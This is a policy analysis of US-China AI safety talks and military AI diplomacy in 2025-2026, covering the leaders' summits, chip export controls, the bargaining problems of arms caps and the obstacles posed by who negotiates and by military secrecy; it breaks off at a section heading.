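Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan on 30 October 2025. They mainly discussed tariffs, rare earths and soybeans. The Chinese account listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside telephone fraud and infectious diseases. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about chips. Hegseth met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia the next day. He later announced, without mentioning AI, that the two militaries would set up channels to prevent and calm incidents.

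According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration in this period was lukewarm about reviving a dialogue on AI safety and dealt with China on AI mostly through chip controls.

### Beijing and a narrower agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. Five weeks later Trump visited Beijing. He told Fox News straight afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), a *Guardian* preview of the Washington summit, therefore seems to be wrong to describe AI as "surprisingly absent" from the Beijing talks.

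Trump said that he had talked to Xi about America's large lead, and that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

Bessent was more specific, describing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments share this interest, and both want to keep their own models, but the protocol he described does not cover what their armed forces may do with them. AI Safety China reports that he expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks; they began after 18 weeks.

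Meanwhile, American analysts disagreed about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would somewhat constrain China's development of AI and modestly constrain American capabilities. The consultant Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines, including one on "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went too far. They proposed that technical officials meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Under their proposal, neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's.

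One practical advantage of their plan is that talks without bargaining have less to deadlock over. But it would deliberately keep limits on military AI off the agenda, at least until trust improved, and they did not suggest another place to discuss those limits. The talks that followed were much closer to their plan than to McGuire's or Triolo's.

### New York and Washington

By early September officials were preparing an agenda. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites sources who said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI and had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. The United States also planned to complain about Chinese companies' alleged *distillation* of American models, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. Scott Singer of the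 Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese had expressed concern that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. None of these subjects is military, although a state could use the same cyber tools in a war.

Beijing settled late on He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with Bessent, to lead its side of the talks. Chen's sources had mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policy on AI and semiconductors, as an alternative. On 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, despite its title. It covers the AI talks in one sentence and doesn't list the topics discussed.

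The Americans talked more. They proposed the notification mechanism, and Bessent explained the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). He described the dangers of runaway AI agents and criminal or terrorist misuse, consistent with his remarks in May.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, they agreed to the proposed dialogue and named it. The White House promised a "next exchange" by November, so it evidently counted New York as the first. It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still used "AI".

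The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting also contained the phrase "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the Lima statement. The new wording is broader because it covers all AI, but vaguer because it doesn't specify any decision that a human has to make.

The summit's one military item in this area was faster work on crisis communications between the armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists this separately from the AI channel. Lonergan notes that the AI arrangements would not slow either country's development of the technology and had no means of verification or enforcement.

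Two days after Xi went home, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). He repeated the position China had taken in Geneva more than two years earlier, that the United Nations should be central to governing AI.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The fullest list of expectations for the November talks appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, and it did not include weapons. Somebody involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so specific questions would have to wait for the next round. Yuyuan Tantian expected officials to work out what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also expected them to decide which incidents each side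 must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described a similar agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) had reported in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel.

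The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but neither the official Chinese account, from Xinhua, nor Bessent's description of the results on television mentioned a session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, the caption to a Caixin column by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as scheduled for November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place.

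Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since the September texts didn't specify who had to take part. Bessent and He could also have discussed the subject privately. But a conversation between presidents could hardly have settled reporting deadlines or the definition of a serious incident, and there is no public sign that anyone else has settled them.

The Shenzhen commitment on human involvement in military decisions was not on any of these published agendas. The closest thing to it was Bessent's phrase about human judgment, which he applied to advanced models in general. The presidents can evidently add a military subject at short notice, but no officials seem to have done the preparatory work for this one, and Trump himself said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

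### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of their tariff truce. Neither government has announced an AI item. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had stripped down the G20's own agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. That leaves them free to raise other subjects, including the Shenzhen understanding.

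The other G20 members are unlikely to press the United States and China for rules. At a G20 meeting on innovation around the start of September, the United States urged governments to avoid regulating AI, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific rules. Chen calls this a rare case of the two agreeing on technology. The principles concern civilian regulation, so they don't prevent a military agreement, but they show that Beijing can put aside its usual calls for global rules when it wants a successful summit.

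### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks have regularly covered the military questions missing from these agendas. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes a network of such dialogues at universities and think tanks. The one between Brookings and Tsinghua predates any official US-China dialogue on AI. Its participants include people who know how their governments work. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who look back on seven years of such talks in Brookings' *From Geneva*, both served in Barack Obama's White House.

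The group has spent much of its effort on terminology. This was worth doing because the two governments use different names for AI itself in the official record, and they are unlikely to mean the same thing by "human control" or "incident". A Chinese diplomat who uses his government's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon means one that nobody can switch off, but an American could hear a promise about every weapon that picks its own targets. An agreed glossary wouldn't oblige either of them to accept the other's definition, but it would reveal the misunderstanding before they signed anything.

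Participants have also worked on ranking possible military AI crises, so that officials with little time would know which to discuss first. A hypothetical example shows why this is hard. Suppose two uncrewed boats have a 20% chance of colliding in a given year, and one such collision in 1,000 would lead to war. Suppose an AI warning system has a 0.1% chance a year of falsely reporting a nuclear attack, and one such report in ten would lead to war. The collision is then twice as likely to cause a war, at 0.02% a year against 0.01%. But if a war started by a false alarm would be 100 times as destructive, the false alarm's expected harm is 50 times as great.

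Nobody has good figures for these probabilities, and the two countries might weigh the damage differently. China, with the smaller nuclear arsenal, might put AI that helps find its missile launchers at the top of its list. American officers who patrol near the Chinese coast might worry more about collisions. Ranking the risks would help even if the two countries disagreed, since officials could start with whatever appeared near the top of both lists.

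It is hard to trace any official decision to this group. The experts had discussed the subject of the Lima statement for years, but the Pentagon had already made a stronger pledge in 2022, so American officials did not need Brookings to suggest it. On 12 May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and the governments agreed on a channel four months later. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar suggestion the same week, as AI Safety China records, and American think tanks had their own ideas, so Xiao's influence is plausible but can't be separated from theirs.

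The best-documented case of unofficial influence is that of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. According to Chen, he became an important go-between before the September talks and sounded out the Chinese on American proposals. He was carrying messages for a government that had already decided what it wanted. Unofficial experts may well have the most effect as go-betweens, or when they supply wording that officials can adopt quickly. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author suggest steps on acceptable military uses, could provide such wording if officials ever try to define the Shenzhen understanding.

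### Russia and the three-way declaration

The United States and Russia have far more experience of arms control with each other, but they have made no more progress on AI. Biden and Vladimir Putin started a strategic stability dialogue in June 2021. Their delegations met twice in the following months and set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to include cyberattacks and perhaps military AI. The groups had barely started when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States suspended the dialogue.

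New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, then broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though he said Russia would respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not formally agreed to this by the time the treaty ended in February 2026.

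Missiles in silos are among the easiest weapons to count, and Russia and the United States had decades of practice at it. Their agreement still failed, because of a war and a collapse in relations, so better methods of inspecting AI would not be enough to sustain a treaty. But Russian and American negotiators could restart with a tested set of definitions and procedures, while nothing comparable exists for AI.

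Trump wanted nuclear arms control to be a central topic when he, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no date for that dialogue and commits none of them to any reduction (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin conceded that the goals were not ambitious.

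The promise does have some value, because a dialogue about risks lets Beijing take part without discussing the size of its arsenal. China has long refused formal nuclear talks, arguing that it has far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia. Outside experts put its arsenal at roughly 600 warheads in 2025, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two.

It would also be a natural place to bring up AI. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had proposed that China and the United States extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, and add practical rules for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, because he considered a total ban on such AI unrealistic. Three of those five countries met at Shenzhen and reaffirmed a principle about nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report pledges on fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and legal immunity for state officials, but none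 on who or what may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

### Measures that have never reached an official agenda

No published agenda or account of the US-China talks includes any of the following ideas. Officials may have raised some of them in private, and multilateral bodies have discussed a few.

| Proposed measure | Closest the two governments have come |
|---|---|
| Rules for how uncrewed vehicles behave near foreign forces | Maritime safety talks, whose topics for 2027 are unpublished |
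| Lights or signals that show how autonomous a vehicle is | Nothing known |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Nothing known |
| Limits on AI in nuclear warning, or in finding nuclear forces | The Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| A minimum time or standard of evidence for approving targets | The Shenzhen understanding, which has no published definition |
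| A cap on autonomous weapons or large uncrewed vehicles | UN talks in Geneva, which concern rules rather than numbers |
| A shared ceiling on computing power | Nothing known |
| A halt to the most advanced training | A plan to compare methods of testing models before release |
| Agreed red lines for sabotaging AI projects | Nothing known |
| Inspections, chip registries or power monitoring | Nothing known |
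| Tamper-evident logs of human decisions | Nothing known |

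## Relative advantage and chip controls as obstacles to limits

A cap on drones or computing power must set how much each country may keep, and when one country is ahead, any limit favours one side. The leader fears giving away its advantage, and the follower fears making its inferiority permanent. Each also doubts that the other would keep the agreement if the balance of power later shifted.

### Who would refuse each kind of cap

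A leading state might have 10 units of some military capability, such as squadrons of uncrewed ships or large clusters of chips, while a follower has 6.

| Proposal | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal freeze**: both stop where they are | 10 | 6 | The follower, which would have to stay behind |
| **Equal ceiling** of 8 | 8 | 8 | The leader, which would scrap 2 units while its rival built 2 |
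| **Proportional cut**: both give up half | 5 | 3 | The follower, if 3 units are too few to defend it; perhaps also the leader, whose margin falls from 4 to 2 |

These refusals depend on what each government expects to happen without a deal. Suppose the leader starts with 10 units and the follower with 6. If the leader adds 1 unit a year and the follower adds 2, they will be level at 14 after four years, so a freeze would deny the follower its chance to catch up. If the growth rates are reversed, the leader will be ahead by 18 to 10, so the follower should welcome a freeze and the leader should refuse it. A freeze is hardest to negotiate when both governments are optimistic. A leader that expects to pull away and a follower that expects to catch up will both turn it down, although at least one of them must be wrong.

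The proportional cut changes what the two forces can do, even though it looks fair because the ratio stays at 10 to 6. A follower that needs 4 units to be sure some would survive an attack can't accept 3, even if the leader thinks the offer is generous. The leader may also have a minimum if its forces have to fight thousands of kilometres from home.

A compromise of 10 and 8 might suit both governments if they disliked the cost and danger of the race enough, but they would also have to believe it would last.

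### Promises after a shift in power

Suppose the leader has 10 units and the follower has 8 when they sign a deal, but the follower has more factories. If the deal ended, the follower could add 4 units a year and the leader only 1, so after a year the follower would be ahead by 12 to 11. The leader can foresee this when it signs, so it may prefer to keep racing while it is still ahead.

James Fearon made this *commitment problem* a standard explanation of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. A state can't guarantee that its future government won't exploit strength it gains later. Unlike the trust problem discussed earlier, this one can arise even when the rival is sincere at signing. Inspectors don't solve it, because they look for hidden violations and a state can leave a treaty openly.

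The follower has a similar fear. Under a freeze at 10 and 6 units, both countries would keep improving their software. If those improvements doubled the effectiveness of each of the leader's units and raised that of the follower's by half, their effective strength would be 20 and 9. The leader could then press for concessions, over Taiwan for example, and the follower would have given up the right to build the forces that might have let it refuse.

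### How large the American lead is

The American lead in publicly available models is a matter of months, but American companies also keep some models back. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April, it gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. The group later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so American officials can download and test most of them. Chinese officials have to guess what Mythos can do, and cautious ones will err towards overestimating it.

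The gap in chips is wider. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Those shares are more than a year old and are based on chips' locations, so China's share excludes the American chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China was trying to build its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He gave no measurement and was defending the policy meant to keep China behind.

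The choice of what to cap therefore matters a great deal to Beijing. Freezing each country's stock of chips would lock in a gap of roughly five to one, while freezing the abilities of public models would lock in a gap of months. China may lead in small drones, since its companies make most of the world's commercial ones and could switch some of their factories to military work. A single treaty covering chips and drones might make a trade possible because a different country would lead in each, but there is no agreed way to compare the value of drones and data centres.

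### Statements about the lead

American officials say they intend to stay ahead. Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", so in his view the United States can keep people involved in major military operations without losing any of its lead. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development when he described the dialogue earlier in November. Trump told CBS around the same time that he did not mind guardrails but did not want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

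Trump was blunter in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of robust regulation", and promising not to allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He was addressing an economic meeting and did not mention weapons, so his remarks do not rule out a cap on armed drones. They are much harder to reconcile with a limit on compute, which would have to apply to companies as well as armed forces.

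Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call for human control of AI. The two leaders were closer than the headline suggests, since Xi also told the gathering that AI was an engine of growth and urged its members to use more of it. In September, according to ChinaTechNews, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow development of the most advanced models and complained of "fearmongering". A country that is behind but expects to catch up would probably reject a slowdown.

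Both governments might reject a ceiling even if neither had a rival, because it would reduce the economic benefits they want from AI. Their statements are consistent with the bargaining problem, but don't show how much of their resistance comes from it.

### China's smaller nuclear arsenal

Nuclear weapons are a cleaner test because nobody expects warheads to raise economic growth. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and cites a Pentagon estimate that it will probably exceed 1,000 by the end of the decade. *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* (Prothom Alo) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that the arsenal has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023.

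When New START expired in February, the American official Thomas DiNanno named the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile as a priority for arms control. He also hinted that the United States could enlarge its own arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that China would not join negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the American or Russian scale. He accused Washington of "seeking excuses for promoting nuclear hegemony" (Fortune, 2026). On 16 October the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand that China join such talks unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

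Beijing may have softened a little since then. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat the old demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would engage in arms control. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He called deep cuts "a hard thing to do for me".

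If Trump reported the offer accurately, it is surprisingly modest. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads, so a cut of 2,000 would still leave it with about five times as many as China, compared with at least eight times now. That would mean China can tolerate being behind, provided the country ahead gives up more. But the only account of the offer is a paraphrase by Trump, who tends to describe deals as close. He also has to consider Russia, which would become much stronger relative to the United States if it did not make the same cut.

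Sean King, a consultant whom Feng quotes, doubts that Beijing wants a deal at all, saying it "wants more nukes, not fewer." On his reading, the argument about scale is an excuse that will last only until China has built what it wants. China's current behaviour doesn't settle whether he is right, because a country adding 100 warheads a year has good reason to wait whether it cares about fairness or only about numbers. If Washington offered a large cut and China still refused a deal, that would support King's reading.

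### The November rule on overseas data centres

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to stop this.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or several other countries. Because Washington thinks traders divert chips to China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips there, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. EconoTimes'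 *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data-centre access at 12 million TPP, a measure of processing performance used in export rules. That is about 760 H100 chips, so small customers should fall below it.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) mentions a 90-day delay, which would give Chinese firms renting the chips until about mid-February.

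Washington presents the rule as a security measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop buyers from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter by consultation. Beijing had already raised chip restrictions in Geneva in 2024, but the Americans would not negotiate over them.

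The administration had reasons to act quickly that were unrelated to Xi's schedule. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier in a scandal that drew attention to the company's dealings in Asia, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. These pressures explain the timing more simply than a deliberate signal to Xi, though it could look like one.

The rule's authorship is more awkward for the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue for the American side, so He Lifeng's main counterpart on AI safety runs a department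 that helped write the chip rule. This makes it harder for officials to present chips and AI safety as separate subjects.

The United States still allows some AI chip sales to China. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

### Leverage, time and suspicion

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls give the United States something to trade. Export controls have worked that way at least once. In the truce that followed the 2025 Busan meeting, the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. The truce eased trade restrictions on both sides, but neither country accepted any military restraint.

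Chip controls give Washington leverage in talks on military AI only if it is prepared to relax them, and nobody in the administration has publicly offered to do so in return for limits. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls to keep the US lead as large as possible, would leave them out of the AI dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would too, and they specifically reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models. Leaving chip controls out is sensible for talks about shared technical risks, but it would also remove the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for a cap on military AI.

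Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, which also weakens the leverage. If they don't want the chips they can already buy, permission to buy more is worth little. Access to Nvidia's best chips would be worth more, but an administration that has just closed the rental market is unlikely to sell them outright.

Beijing has leverage of its own. China had 91% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), and its suspension of some export controls expires on 10 January 2027. Feng argues that Beijing also demands concessions in return for attending talks, and points to a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Trump had still not approved by mid-November.

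The case that controls delay a rival from catching up is stronger. In the earlier example, a follower that adds 2 units a year to the leader's 1 closes a gap of 4 in four years. If controls cut its growth to 1.5 units a year, it needs eight years. The controls would do less to slow a build-up of small drones, which can run on much weaker chips. They also encourage China to make its own chips, and Bessent himself links the shortage of H200 orders to that effort.

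The extra four years could make a limit easier or harder to reach. If diplomats used them to develop inspections and test smaller agreements, the two countries might be ready for a cap before China caught up. But a country with a comfortable lead has less reason to offer a cap, and one that expects to catch up eventually may decide to wait. Chip controls would help most if they convinced Beijing that catching up would take too long or cost too much, but China's spending on its own chip industry suggests they have not.

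Chinese officials have consistently called the controls a form of containment, and there is little reason to doubt that they believe it. But the controls may not stop talks. Xi went to Woodside a month after Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023. He also met Trump three days after the latest rule came out, and by the American account that summit produced the Shenzhen understanding. Arms sales to Taiwan did end the nuclear talks in 2024, so disputes over Taiwan seem more likely than chip controls to end a dialogue.

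Suspicion may instead weaken the content of talks. A Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to hold China back will see a proposed cap on compute as another chip control, and can cite many American statements in support. BigGo Finance reported that the Shenzhen talks produced no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. The presidents agreed only to measures that did not require either country to give up chips or weapons.

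### Unequal rivals that have agreed on limits

Rivals with unequal forces have accepted limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the ratio between the American and Japanese battleship fleets at 10 to 6. Japan had asked for 10 to 7 but accepted less, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet sufficient near home. The American negotiators also knew how far they could push because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams.

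The United States, which was building enough battleships to overtake Britain, also made a concession by offering to scrap many of them unfinished. Congress was reluctant to pay for them all, so the United States might never have gained the lead it offered to give up.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based long-range missiles at 1,054 and about 1,600. The United States accepted the smaller number because it was ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not count, and in fitting several warheads to one missile. The freeze let each side lead in something. It also came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which is not an encouraging precedent for talks with China now.

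The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best case for negotiating from strength. In 1979, NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983 but returned in 1985, and the treaty eventually required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Supporters and critics of leverage can both cite this history, because the deployment first broke up the talks and then gave Moscow a reason to make concessions to get the missiles removed. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also contributed greatly to the result. Washington had offered since 1981 to give up its missiles if Moscow did the same, but it has made no such offer about its chip controls.

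In these cases negotiators offered the side that felt exposed something other than equal numbers, such as unfortified islands or the removal of a missile that could reach Soviet command posts within minutes. For China the equivalent might be computing power, but exported chips can't be recalled if Beijing breaks its promise.

Rented computing power avoids part of that problem, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes. Washington could therefore allow access three months at a time, as long as China kept to a limit, though China would keep any model it had already trained. The November rule leaves room for such an offer because it requires licences for chips in these data centres but does not ban the rentals outright. Neither government is known to have suggested one.

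## Negotiators, military secrecy and domestic politics as obstacles

A deal that exchanged rented computing power for a cap on armed drones would need negotiators with the authority to discuss both chip controls and the armed forces. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, deal with chips, tariffs and rare earths. Neither commands troops or buys weapons, and nothing public suggests that either president has asked them to negotiate about troops or weapons.

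### Trade officials in charge of the AI talks

The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted a senior American official who said that Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, "are the point guys on China". The administration evidently chose them for their familiarity with the Chinese negotiators rather than for technical expertise.

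That choice is reasonable because trade officials meet often and Bessent has Trump's confidence. Curi and Caputo's sources said companies trusted him too, and he had helped repair Anthropic's relations with the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon.

But the subjects discussed depend partly on who is negotiating. Bessent said before the New York meeting that he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" and expected to discuss both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. A naval officer would have asked different questions, such as what a Chinese patrol boat does when it loses its radio link.

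*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong at the last talks, in Geneva. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that only the Americans brought technical experts. Singer adds that the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society says the Americans were generalists too, and that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president. Both American team leaders held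 policy posts, so the two accounts may describe different members of the same delegation.

The explanation for the channel's collapse is only partly convincing, because the new administration had little interest in AI safety talks regardless of who staffed them. But the government's AI testing body survived the same transition and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is some evidence that technical institutions last longer.

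### Who could negotiate about weapons

Xinhua's account of the New York talks names only He, Bessent and Greer, none of whom is a defence official or weapons engineer. Someone from the Pentagon may still have attended, since neither government has published an attendance list and Curi and Caputo's sources thought that working-level meetings might continue the next day. But there is no public sign that either country's armed forces regularly take part in the SI Dialogue. The agencies that Geopolitechs lists as supporting the Chinese team in Geneva were all civilian.

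| Channel | Who runs it | What it handles | Authority to limit military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SI Dialogue** | US Treasury; Chinese vice-premier for trade | Advanced models and AI incidents | None known |
| **Military talks** | Defence officials and officers | Crisis calls; encounters at sea and in the air | None known |
| **Arms control talks** | State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Nuclear weapons and strategic stability | The closest fit, but China suspended them in July 2024 |
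| **Summits** | Trump and Xi | Anything they choose | Yes, subject to Congress on the American side |

Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural choice to handle the arms control side of an AI dialogue, because it already covers escalation, deterrence and emerging technology. It also warns that an arms control approach may not work for the testing and release of commercial models, where so much money is at stake. Separate tracks for arms control and commercial models would solve that problem, but somebody would have to decide which track covers a model that can find software flaws for both a bank and an army.

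For now, only the presidents have authority over every agency involved, which may be why both commitments on military AI came out of leaders' meetings, in Lima and Shenzhen. However, leaders don't have time to define terms, and Asia Society argues that their endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can follow it up.

Bessent at least sits on the National Security Council with the defence secretary, but He Lifeng has no seat on the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces.

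### What negotiators are allowed to know

When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on strategic weapons in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of the Soviet diplomats, who were not cleared to hear it. The talks still produced the missile freeze of 1972, largely because American satellites had already counted the Soviet missiles and the Americans could supply the figures. Relying on satellite counts would not work for targeting software, because satellites cannot see it.

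American secrecy would also hinder talks. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified test of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Asia Society explains that the test is secret because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do. When the two sides discuss which incidents to report, American officials would therefore have to declassify their definition of a dangerous model or invent another one to offer Beijing.

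Congress has also restricted what American officers may show their Chinese counterparts. A 1999 law bars military contacts that would give the People's Liberation Army "inappropriate exposure" to advanced American capabilities, including surveillance, reconnaissance and nuclear operations. Officers can still discuss safety at sea, but demonstrating how an American system selects targets would be hard to reconcile with the law.

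The PLA discloses much less. China published seven defence white papers between 1998 and 2010 but only three in the following decade. Chinese officials have long argued that a weaker country has more to lose from openness, and that states should be open about their intentions before their capabilities. The argument is self-serving but has some merit. CNAS describes the Chinese military's AI aspirations as "clear but untested", and a Chinese officer who spoke frankly might confirm that the systems don't work very well.

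Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, therefore advises both governments to build on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and to cooperate as much as they can on less sensitive subjects. Before the Beijing summit in May, other Chinese analysts told Wang that Trump and Xi would probably keep to broad political questions, such as setting up channels to discuss the risks of military AI.

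Some former American officials want an AI dialogue with China because they think it would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for persuading sceptical senators, but it also gives Chinese generals another reason to avoid talks.

### Knowledge inside private companies

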